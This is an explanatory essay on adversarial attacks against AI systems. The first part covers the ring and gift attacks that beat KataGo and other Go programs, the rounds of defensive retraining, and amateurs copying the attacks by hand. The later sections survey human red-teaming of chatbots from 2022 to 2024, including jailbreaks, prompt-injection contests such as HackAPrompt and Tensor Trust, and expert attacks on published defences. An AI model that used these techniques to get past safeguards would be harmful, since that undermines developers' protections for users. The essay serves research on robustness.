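He gave this explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay from early 2023. Its author doubted that rings fully explained the problem, since KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supported his view, because those problems contain no large ring. If someone edits a position to break the ring but leaves the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement usually disappears. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that were identical except for a stone or two that closed the ring, and found that a few parts of one late layer of the network responded very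 differently. Neither finding proves that the network counts liberties twice. Wu was a little over 70% confident in the general explanation.

### An attacker that loses to beginners

The cyclic attacker was a weak Go player by ordinary standards. Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a novice at Go, played it twice and won by 65.5 points with White and 36.5 with Black, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. He beat the earlier pass attacker by more than 250 points in each of two games. The team let the public play the cyclic attacker for a month on KGS, an online Go server, and after more than 2,300 games its rank was around 17 kyu. Amateur ranks rise from about 30 kyu, for a complete beginner, to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan upwards, so 17 kyu is a novice's level.

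These results complete a rock-paper-scissors loop in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and novices beat the attacker. The games were slightly unfair to the attacker because it predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the attacker also did poorly against some other KataGo networks whose moves it predicted much more accurately.

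The loop matters because training a new program to beat KataGo could simply have produced a stronger Go program, which would have made KataGo's losses unremarkable. Bad play alone doesn't explain the losses either. The researchers tried several crude strategies, such as playing random moves around the edge of the board or copying KataGo's moves in mirror image, and none did well once KataGo had even four visits.

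### Pelrine's games

Pelrine is a 6-dan amateur, one level below the top amateur ranking, according to the Financial Times. The essay on superhuman Go programs compares his level to that of an international master in chess, the title below grandmaster. He studied the attacker's game records and then played without computer help.

Press reports said he had beaten KataGo in 14 of 15 games. His opponent was JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that someone outside the team ran on KGS, where it was then the strongest bot available. The paper's win rate of over 90% refers to the same 15 games. *Human games* lists the other opponents separately.

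| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | Ranked 9 dan on KGS, even games | 14 wins in 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Bot starts with 3, 5 or 9 extra stones | Won at each handicap |
| KataGo, with a network Wu trained for a tournament | 100,000 visits | At least one win |
| Leela Zero, another open-source program | 100,000 visits | At least one win |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | 6 wins in 9 |

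*Human games* identifies JBXKata005 by its rank, so the 14 wins can't be compared directly with the attacker's results at known numbers of visits. The games at 100,000 visits show that Pelrine could beat a program using far more visits than KataGo needs to surpass human players, but not how often he could do it.

Pelrine used the attacker's method but played better Go in the rest of the game. Against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he had built the inner group by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the position so that KataGo's best move, by normal standards, was to complete the ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned on move 210. In the nine-stone game, the bot had the inner group surrounded from the start, and Pelrine's own encirclement was full of holes. The bot could easily have made a living group inside it or captured important stones, but it did neither. A professional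 with a nine-stone head start would almost never lose to any opponent.

Pelrine's trick worked in all 15 games, including the one he lost. In that game he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had built up enough points elsewhere on the board to win anyway.

According to Engadget, Pelrine said the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. The essay's author told readers that they probably couldn't do it themselves. But in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, another member mentioned that a 5-kyu player, roughly ten ranks below Pelrine, had reported a successful attempt about two months earlier. One self-reported success doesn't show how often such a player would win, so the level of skill needed for a record like Pelrine's remains unclear.

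### Other programs and other players

The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won a few games against two other superhuman programs. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and Facebook's ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). The rates are low, but a 17-kyu player should never beat such programs. One of the researchers calculated that someone who scored 3.5% against the world's top-ranked player would rank among the best 250.

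The attacker also had a handicap in these games because it predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, while Pelrine could adapt. His 6 wins in 9 games against Leela Zero came at 4,096 visits, and the attacker faced it at up to 40,000, so their win rates aren't directly comparable. But the difference is large, and he also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. He had learned to build a ring and capture it, a general idea that works against any program that misjudges rings. The attacker's version depended much more on how one particular network replied.

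Other people soon repeated the trick. Wang and colleagues report that players used it against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and the strong Chinese program FineArt. One of the researchers said that a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili appeared to have beaten versions of KataGo after giving them a nine-stone handicap. The same user posted a video in which Golaxy, another Chinese program, misjudges positions with rings. This suggests Golaxy has the same weakness, but it is easier to show a program misjudging a prepared position than losing a whole game.

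Wu also confirmed both attacks independently. A commenter on the essay suggested that only KataGo had the flaw, but withdrew the claim after Wu replied that he had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo by hand on positions with rings, and that all three misjudged them badly. These programs all learned through self-play with convolutional networks, so Wu thinks that combination causes the flaw.

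### Who found the weakness

People had found flaws in Go programs before. Many programs misread ladders, long chases across the board in which each side has only one sensible move at a time. They also went wrong in a few very complicated openings. Wu had dealt with both problems in KataGo by giving the network the result of a separate ladder calculation and adding many opening variations to its training. People had also found tricks similar to the pass attack. In the 2022 forum thread, one player claimed to have used the attack against Leela Zero more than a year earlier. A former moderator recalled a cheat who had provoked a bot into passing too soon and exploited this from several accounts.

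The ring weakness was harder to find because people had to discover both that programs misjudge rings and how to make a program build one and leave it undefended. Wu wrote in RobertJasiek's thread that the misjudgement had come to light in 2020 or 2021. Wang and colleagues didn't know about it until after their attacker had found it. As far as they could tell, nobody had used it to win games in the years that people had been playing KataGo. Their attacker made the second discovery over about a million games, while all the teams in OpenAI Five's public event played just over 7,000 in total.

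The attacker took a long time to find the trick, even with so many games. About 220 million steps into its training, it was beating KataGo playing without search by attacking large groups, mostly not rings, that were short of liberties. That method almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The attacker began to target mainly rings at around 270 million steps, and it needed nearly 500 million to beat a searching KataGo consistently. Meanwhile, it won less often against the weak network at the start of its curriculum. According to the team's Go expert, that network probably failed to detect the traps too. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones.

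Pelrine recognised a usable plan in the attacking program's game records. That took domain skill, as did keeping the rest of the board close enough for the capture to decide the game. The program had target knowledge, from unlimited queries to KataGo's network, but hardly any skill at Go. A person would probably have needed both kinds of expertise. A strong amateur who didn't know about rings would lose to KataGo, and a complete beginner who did know about them might struggle to surround anything.

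Pelrine also benefited from playing bots whose networks stayed fixed. Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, but the bots on KGS had apparently not yet received the new networks. *Early adversarial training* calls the added training only partially successful.

### The argument over "superhuman"

The researchers made a stronger claim in their paper's title as the attack improved. The first version was called *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, 2022). After the cyclic attack, they changed "Professional-Level" to "Superhuman". Tseng (2023) also calls the programs superhuman in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an account for general readers, and treats the defeats as blind spots.

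In the essay that Wu commented on, by contrast, the author argued that if strong amateurs can beat the best programs, there are probably no superhuman Go programs yet. The original title called Go "unsolved". Several commenters objected that a solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known, which has never been true of full-size Go, and the author changed the title.

One commenter raised the more serious objection that the title was misleading, because a computer had found the strategy using a substantial fraction of the compute needed to train KataGo. The author replied that a chess player who used a computer to find a flaw in the opening of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, then memorised it and won, would still have beaten Carlsen. The commenter answered that if the player had queried a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times, it would be doubtful who deserved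 the credit. The author credited Pelrine because he had to apply a general idea to new positions by himself, as a player does with advice from a human coach.

The author has the stronger case on the match results. Pelrine chose every move, and the nine-stone game shows that he could use the idea from a starting position unlike those in the attacker's even games. But the commenter is right that the wins don't show a strong amateur could have beaten KataGo through human study alone, and years of public play suggest that this would have been difficult.

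Whether KataGo counts as superhuman depends on its opponents. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength by starting from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and adding up rating differences between programs. They state that this method assumes strength is transitive, an assumption that their attacker violates. The estimate is reasonable for opponents who play normal Go, as those professionals did, but it can't predict the result against someone who has learned to capture rings. Pelrine's games suggest that a professional who spent some time learning the method would have beaten the unrepaired KataGo far more often than not.

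## Go programs trained to resist the attack, 2022 to 2026

A novice can learn the defence against the ring attack in one sentence: capture the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. Programs were harder to fix. In December 2022 Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training, and Tseng and colleagues later tried two other defences. The retrained programs seldom lost to the attacks they had trained on, but each time researchers could train a new attacker that beat them, usually with another kind of ring.

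### Starting games from ring positions

Self-play rarely produces large rings in danger of capture, so Wu wrote such positions by hand, based on the attacker's games, and had KataGo start 0.08% of its self-play games from them. KataGo played both sides, so its network could learn who actually won. Online players kept finding other arrangements of rings, and as Wu added these, the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

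KataGo's May 2023 network beat the original attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games without any search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But Wu had written in RobertJasiek's forum thread that one repaired network had improved mostly in positions only a few moves before the capture. Networks trained by self-play learn such sequences from the end backwards. Once a network correctly judges the last few positions, a search that starts slightly earlier can reach them, and later networks learn from the results of that search. Wu thought that until this process had gone further, a player who made the capture inevitable early enough could probably still exploit KataGo.

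Wang and colleagues resumed their attacker's training against the May 2023 KataGo network. It then won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, compared with 97% before KataGo was trained to resist the attack. Its training took 13% as much computation as the KataGo network's, including the original attacker's training, which Tseng and colleagues count for all their attackers.

By December 2023 KataGo had received more than twice as much training on rings. In one of two attacks on this version, Tseng and colleagues started from an early copy of the original attacker, saved before it had learned to target rings, and trained it in the hope that it would find a new strategy, which it did. This "gift" attacker was trained with 6% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits. They estimate that this version of KataGo needs only 64 visits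 to surpass the best human players.

The gift attack depends on superko, a rule that forbids a move if it would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The attacker sets up a position where KataGo plays a pointless stone and lets the attacker capture two. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but superko forbids it, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids, and the gift would have gained nothing even without the rule. KataGo usually saw the trap when it searched more, and the attacker's win rate fell sharply above 1,024 visits.

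The researchers trained the other attacker, which they called "continuous", for several months against successive KataGo networks. It won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, with 13% of KataGo's computation. It still used rings, but unlike the original attacker, it built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training had taught KataGo to stop many ring attacks, leaving only a narrow set that worked reliably.

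In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attackers to KataGo's training, and KataGo quickly learned to handle them. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the continuous attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained a "big" attacker, named after its large, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

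Training the big attacker took 9% as much computation as training KataGo, but most of that came from earlier training. The new training took 293 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 graphics processor), or 0.7% of the about 41,500 used to train KataGo's network. This was enough to beat the latest repair, and the researchers stopped while the attacker's win rate was still rising.

The big attacker also beat the December 2023 network, and at 65,536 visits it won more often than the continuous attacker (35% compared with 27%). KataGo evidently already had both weaknesses in December, and training on examples of one did not remove the other.

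### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had to keep KataGo useful for ordinary players, so he gave only a small part of its training to rings. Tseng and colleagues were willing to lose some playing strength for a more robust program. They started with the 2022 network and the original attacker and ran nine rounds of training. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Once the defender's results levelled off, they froze it and trained the attacker against it.

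Each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on, at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, even though that attacker played weak Go. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds. Training the defenders took 282 GPU-days across all nine rounds, compared with 5,114 for the attackers.

The ninth attacker still won 59% of games against the ninth defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training the attacker took 26% as much computation as training the defender, including the computation used to train the earlier attackers that the defender had trained on. Every attacker in the series used a ring, but the group inside the ring varied. It was very large in the second round, for example, and a small diamond in the ninth. A person who could defend against one version could almost certainly defend against the others.

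The ninth attacker had trained against every defender in turn, which an outsider attacking a finished program could not do. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another attacker from the early copy that had not yet learned to target rings, and let it play only the final defender. It developed a new ring attack. They named this attacker "atari", the Go term for a group that the opponent can capture on the next move, because it left many of its own stones in that state.

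The atari attacker lets the defender build a ring with bamboo joints in it. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a gap between them. It is normally a strong shape, because if an opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner can connect through the other half. At the end, the attacker threatens to cut one of the joints. The defender connects it, which fills its own last spare liberty, and the attacker captures the whole ring. The defender could have saved the ring by capturing any of several exposed stones.

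This attacker, with 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another, which started from the complete original attacker, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. These results suggest that nine rounds of training made the program hard to beat at high search for anyone who had not followed that training. This conclusion is tentative because an attacker can stall for a long time and then improve suddenly, as the original one did.

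Results against unfamiliar opponents also suggest that the nine rounds gave broader protection than Wu's hand-written positions. The ninth attacker won 36% of its games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it had never played that version before. The continuous attacker, which had trained against that KataGo, won only 5% against the ninth defender. The protection also made the ninth defender weaker in ordinary play. The undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against it when both used 4,096 visits, though both were still far stronger than any person.

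### A different kind of network

Wu had blamed the weakness partly on convolutional networks, which pass a count of liberties from stone to stone and may miscount when the stones form a ring. *Vision transformer*, a page on the researchers' website, explains that they built a vision transformer to test whether convolution was to blame. This kind of network divides the board into small patches, here two points by two, and lets every patch draw directly on every other patch in each layer, so it doesn't need to pass a count around the ring.

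They trained the new program from scratch through self-play. It was slower to train than a convolutional program and weaker for the same amount of computation, but they estimated that it matched the best human players at 32,768 visits. A version using 65,536 visits reached ninth place on the KGS server.

The transformer had the same weakness. The original attacker, which loses to beginners, had never trained against the transformer but won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. That training took 409 GPU-days, 73% of the 563 used to train the transformer. Including the original attacker's training, the attack took almost five times as much compute as training the transformer. The result is good evidence that transformers can have the weakness, but not that finding it from scratch takes little compute.

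A test on a small board shows that the error depends on the ring. The researchers built an 11-by-11 position that contained a ring and in which Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer put White's average winning chance at 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it evaluated the original position correctly, so a modest amount of search was enough on a board this small.

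The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and grew as the program got stronger. A convolutional program that the researchers trained for comparison became vulnerable at a lower level of strength, so transformers may be slightly more robust. Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might avoid the problem. They cite a 2024 experiment in which a network combining both designs resisted ring positions better than a convolutional one, though not completely. Their own result shows that convolution is not necessary for the weakness, but it does not rule out the other half of Wu's explanation, that self-play produces too few rings to learn from.

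### What Pelrine could still do by hand

An attacking program can query its opponent's network millions of times, so its win rate is weak evidence of what a person could do. Pelrine, who worked on both studies, tried to copy the new attacks himself, again working from game records without computer help.

| Program | Attack he copied | Program's visits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1 | Won |
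| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 256 and 512 | Several attempts, no wins |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Big | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | Won, the easiest of the four attacks |

Pelrine found it easy to make KataGo offer the gift when the program played with one visit, but hard to stay close enough in score for the gift to decide the game. In the game he won, he took the left and bottom of the board and gave KataGo the top and right, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo was ahead because it controlled more of the centre, so it did not fight hard for the rest.

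The gift attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to find the attacker's next few moves, which is harder to arrange when KataGo searches more. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those instead. Otherwise, its search predicts that the attacker will reply locally, and it soon finds the danger. The attacking program could apparently balance the whole board precisely enough to make the attack work at 512 visits, but Pelrine could not.

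Ring attacks are easier when KataGo examines the ring less, so a person can hide the danger by starting the trap earlier. But the continuous attack still gave Pelrine the most trouble. He had to reproduce an intricate shape inside the ring, and even then the attack often failed for reasons he couldn't identify. In the game he won, the final threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which he thinks may have drawn KataGo's search away from the ring. KataGo made the same mistake in that position with 4,096 visits.

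The continuous attacker does not seem to use double threats of this kind. It may instead exploit small errors in KataGo's network that only a program with unlimited queries can find. If so, Pelrine's skill at Go made up for his knowing less about KataGo.

The big attack suited him better because its goal is easy to describe. He had to make the inner group large, but not so large that KataGo could invade it or connect the ring to its other stones. He also gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties so that KataGo could not escape by capturing one of them. He did the same against the transformer, which could then escape only if it detected the danger early.

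These games show that a trained person could still beat repaired programs on even terms, but not that a person could do it reliably. Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games against an unrepaired bot, a far higher rate than one win in more than 20 attempts, though he was still working out the method during those attempts. One win in three is too small a sample to estimate a win rate. He played the December 2023 network instead of the May 2024 one, even for the big attack, so that he could compare that attack with the continuous attack. Nobody reported a hand-played win against the May 2024 network, which had trained on more attacks.

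Professionals also played the transformer, without being asked to use any of these tricks. Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, lost his game. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, won the first of his two games without needing a ring or any study of an attacker's games. He played the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence in one corner, which he knew better than the program did. The transformer went wrong, and Li played accurately to the end. Early versions of KataGo had trouble with the same opening until Wu added positions from it to their training. Tseng and colleagues had not given those positions to the transformer. They asked Li to avoid the sequence in the second game, and he lost.

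### Why the repairs did not carry over

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences taught the networks particular shapes instead of the general idea of a ring. Amateurs could almost always defend against all of these attacks. They only need to capture the inner group in most ring attacks and keep the two stones in the gift attack. Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that team members had beaten the attacking programs fairly easily.

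With convolution ruled out, the researchers mainly suspect self-play, in which a program never meets an opponent with different habits. The transformer results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the researchers did not train a strong Go program by any other method. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may instead be common to deep learning in general.

The defences made attacks take more compute. The original attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, the big attacker 3,671 and the ninth-round attacker 7,337. The later two also won less often at 65,536 visits than the original had at ten million. But someone who already has an old attacker can save most of the compute by retraining it, which took 293 GPU-days for the big attacker.

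A defended program needed a larger increase in search to start beating the strongest attackers than it would have needed to beat a copy of itself.

Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program fully, because defending against a known attack is easy. That would require faster ways to find new attacks. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, or updating a program while attackers are still studying it, as Libratus did when it filled gaps in its strategy overnight. They tested none of these ideas in Go.

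### KataGo in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied the program for months. He started each game with two extra stones on the board, worth about 18 points. Even with that advantage he had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice, according to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

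The time limits also favoured Shin. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours plus 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Twenty seconds was still plenty for a program this strong. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says KataGo could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in that time.

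In the first game, Shin's estimated winning chance briefly rose above 99%, but he made a mistake in one corner that lost him the lead and the game. In the second, he used a long opening sequence to settle about a quarter of the board before KataGo could complicate it. Yangcheng Evening News identifies the sequence as the Flying Dagger, the opening Li had used to beat the transformer. Shin had planned to avoid fights, but he cut a large KataGo group in two mid-game and won by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5 points, mostly by securing territory.

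None of these reports describes an attempt to build a ring. Shin tried to protect a lead, which took exceptional skill at Go and some knowledge of how KataGo plays. He told reporters that KataGo does not take desperate risks even when it is behind. The result is surprising because some analysts had thought that as many as six stones might be necessary, but three games are weak evidence. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two of three about 22% of the time. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

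IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that Shin had also said before the match that nobody could currently beat such a program in an even game. That is reasonable for ordinary Go, but Pelrine, an amateur far below Shin's level, had won an even game against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which it should beat any professional.

It is unknown whether anyone could do the same to the current KataGo. In May 2024 the project began releasing larger, stronger networks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because they would have had to change their software first, and no published test since then has established how well newer networks handle rings. The release notes for KataGo 1.16.5 list experimental support for training transformers, but the earlier transformer also lost, so there is little reason to expect a new design alone to remove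 the weakness.

A newly trained attacking program would probably still find a way to beat KataGo, since such programs beat every defence the researchers tested. There is less evidence that a person could. Pelrine's few wins came against programs that had trained on fewer rings than today's networks probably have, and he had fresh records of successful attacks to copy. Without such records, a person would first have to find a ring that KataGo still misjudges.

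## Novices and experts against early chatbots, 2022 to 2024

Someone attacking a chatbot can type anything, while someone attacking a Go program has at most 361 moves to choose from on any turn and has to win a whole game. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are about 10^94 possible messages just 20 tokens long, and developers can test only a tiny fraction of them. The attacker can also start again after each refusal and may need only one harmful answer to succeed.

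Between 2022 and 2024, researchers and contest organisers recorded hundreds of thousands of attempts to beat chatbots, by people with very different amounts of practice. The results are now historical, because developers have replaced nearly all the models involved. Some developers have also added classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for harmful material, as in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

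### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and red-teaming

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Prompt injection is an instruction from someone without authority that the model wrongly obeys. For example, a company might tell a model to translate whatever its customers type, and a customer might get it to write a poem instead. The customer has overridden the company's instruction, but this isn't a jailbreak, because the model wasn't trained to refuse harmless requests like this one. The instruction can also come from a third party. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spammer whose email tells an inbox assistant to list that email first in every search.

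Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, with its owner's permission. The term comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) uses the term more loosely, to include uninvited attacks on chatbots by people who mean no harm and publish what they find.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to make a chatbot say harmful things (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). The workers made 38,961 attempts, most of them conversations of one to four exchanges. After each message they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances per message. They didn't know which of 12 versions of the chatbot they were attacking.

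Workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by that measure about 35% of attempts succeeded. This figure is uncertain because people disagreed about what counted as success. Three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations, and their agreement with each other and with the original worker was 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

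About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, an average of more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 for everyone else. The number of attempts is a poor measure of skill because most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some worked faster by reusing one template with different words filled in.

To estimate each worker's skill, Ganguli and colleagues used a second model to score how harmful the chatbot's answers were. They then calculated the worker's effect on that score, controlling for the chatbot's version and how harmful the worker's stated plan was. Some workers were particularly effective. The researchers plotted the differences between workers as harm scores, not success rates, so it is unclear how much more often a good attacker succeeded than a poor one.

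Anthropic had also tried several defences, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. By the harm score, models trained this way became harder to attack as they got larger, although the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The most resistant versions wrote 16 answers to each message and showed the worker only the two that the scoring model rated least harmful. These versions were often safe because they gave evasive answers. Workers still sometimes got harmful answers despite these defences.

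The crowd also missed some types of attack. Ganguli and colleagues mention that Anthropic's own staff, who presumably knew the models much better, found one while attacking the models informally. None of the workers' attacks involved code, although the models had been trained partly on it. When workers asked for instructions to make drugs or weapons, the researchers weren't sure they knew enough chemistry to judge the answers. Judging whether an attack has worked can therefore require domain expertise.

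### Contests open to anyone

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes HackAPrompt, a 2023 prompt-injection contest that offered $37,500 in prizes and drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries. In each of ten challenges, the organisers gave a model an ordinary task, such as translation, and placed the contestant's text inside those instructions. The contestant had to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. A computer could check either result, so the contest avoided arguments over what counted as harmful.

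The organisers had followed the best practices of the time and thought the challenges were robust. Contestants solved nine of the ten within a few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis and may have no solution.

Contestants could practise on a web page that showed the model's answer immediately. Of their 560,161 attempts there, 7.7% worked, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 prompts they submitted for a score. The submitted prompts had a higher success rate mostly because contestants could test them first.

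Skill still affected who won. The scoring rewarded short prompts and gave double points for success against ChatGPT, so contestants kept refining attacks on challenges they had already solved. Some of the leading teams built software to share prompts, test them in bulk and shorten them. One team's discovery greatly raised scores near the top. The contest therefore suggests that many people could break these models, but that doing so efficiently took more expertise.

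Players of the online game Tensor Trust wrote both the attacks and the defences. Each player instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, to grant access only to someone who entered a secret code. Rivals tried to get in without seeing the code or the instructions, and took part of the player's virtual money if they succeeded. Players made 126,808 attacks and wrote 46,457 defences.

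Toyer and colleagues tracked the attacks over nine weeks. Most players began by simply asking for access. An effective trick then spread through the game, followed later by another that exploited a quirk in how this model handled a rare piece of text. Players could read the attacks that had beaten their own accounts, so they combined parts of them into new ones. A beginner could therefore use methods that had taken someone else weeks to find. The strongest players reused attacks on weak accounts so often that the organisers restricted what top players could type against lower-ranked ones.

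Some of this knowledge carried over to other systems. The researchers adapted three attacks that had shown promise elsewhere to ask three chatbots for a joke about a head of state, which the chatbots normally declined to tell. They worded the request in ten ways. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, but the other two did no better than irrelevant text. Requests for seriously dangerous information required further manual work.

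GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model, resisted a selection of the players' attacks much better than the other models did. The players had developed their attacks against GPT-3.5 Turbo, so this is weaker evidence of GPT-4's robustness than it seems. KataGo's repaired networks also did well against old attacks but then lost to attackers retrained to beat them.

The largest public event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists models from eight organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. According to CyberScoop, participants chose among tasks such as getting a model to produce political misinformation or to reveal a stored credit card number. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the challenges as "broadly accessible". The organisers'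 *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* counts 17,469 conversations by 2,244 people, or about eight per person. The participants included 220 students from 18 US states. These totals don't show how often people succeeded, or whether security specialists did better than the students.

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a smaller experiment that is more informative about people without training. All 92 participants had used ChatGPT before. The researchers sorted them into novices and experts and let half of each group use ChatGPT to help write their attacks. According to Inie and colleagues' summary, people with no computing background or special knowledge of language models could jailbreak them effectively, but those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often. Self-rated knowledge is a crude measure of skill, though the result fits what Anthropic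 saw among its crowdworkers, where beginners could succeed and some people were better than others.

### What practised attackers know

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They started with the most active people in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, a professional security tester, an artist and someone who kept the inventory at a cannabis farm. Their education ranged from high school to doctorates. Attacking earlier kinds of software had usually taken technical knowledge, but these people could work in ordinary English and judge the results by reading them.

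They learned much of what they knew from each other, by posting successful attacks on Twitter, Reddit and Discord, where others copied and adapted them. Many were reluctant to take credit. One interviewee, who had collected examples in a blog post, stressed that most were other people's work. OpenAI Five's opponents in Dota 2 had shared their discoveries in much the same way.

The rest came from trial and error. Interviewees most often called the activity "prompt engineering", but Inie and colleagues argue that "engineering" suggests more planning than most interviewees described. One compared the work to hacking at something with a machete, and several used the language of magic or alchemy. Over time they developed a sense of how a model would react, helped by ordinary uses such as asking for a recipe for sweet potato fries. They most often described the model as a fortress with walls to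 get around, or as an object they could push into a corner.

This kind of folklore can be wrong. Schulhoff and colleagues found that the word "please" was common in HackAPrompt but appeared significantly less often in prompts that worked, although many people believed that a model responds better to politeness. The finding shows why attackers need to test what they hear from others, though it doesn't prove that politeness hurt their chances, because the people who wrote "please" may have been less experienced.

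Inie and colleagues chose interviewees who were already known for attacking models. They had no comparison group of beginners, so the interviews can't show how much this expertise helped.

In an older project, *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), researchers asked people to write quiz questions that a person could answer but a computer system would get wrong. As the writers edited a question, the screen showed the system's predictions and an interpretation of what had led to them, so the writers could see which changes led the system toward a wrong answer and build on those. A chatbot attacker usually sees only the reply and has to guess the reason for it.

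Unlike chatbot attackers, the quiz writers also had to keep their questions fair to human players, since anyone can defeat a quiz program with a question that makes no sense. Writing fair questions took knowledge of the subject. The writers combined this domain skill with target knowledge, which they got from the screen. Pelrine's wins over KataGo depended on a similar combination, although he got his target knowledge from another program's games.

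### Experienced attackers against newer defences

By 2024, researchers had published defences that stopped nearly every automated attack in standard tests. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four of these defences against experienced human attackers. Most had already red-teamed at least three leading language models before release. The attackers worked for Scale AI, which sells such testing.

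All four defences protected versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. RR and Cygnet disrupt the model's internal activity when it begins to produce something harmful. LAT trains the model to resist harmful requests while researchers disturb that internal activity. DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. The test used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection.

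| Defence | Experienced people | Best single automated attack | At least one of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the share of requests for which an attack succeeded. Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks on the first three defences. For Cygnet, they took the automated results from its developers' paper. The developers may have given the model different instructions, so that row is not a direct comparison.

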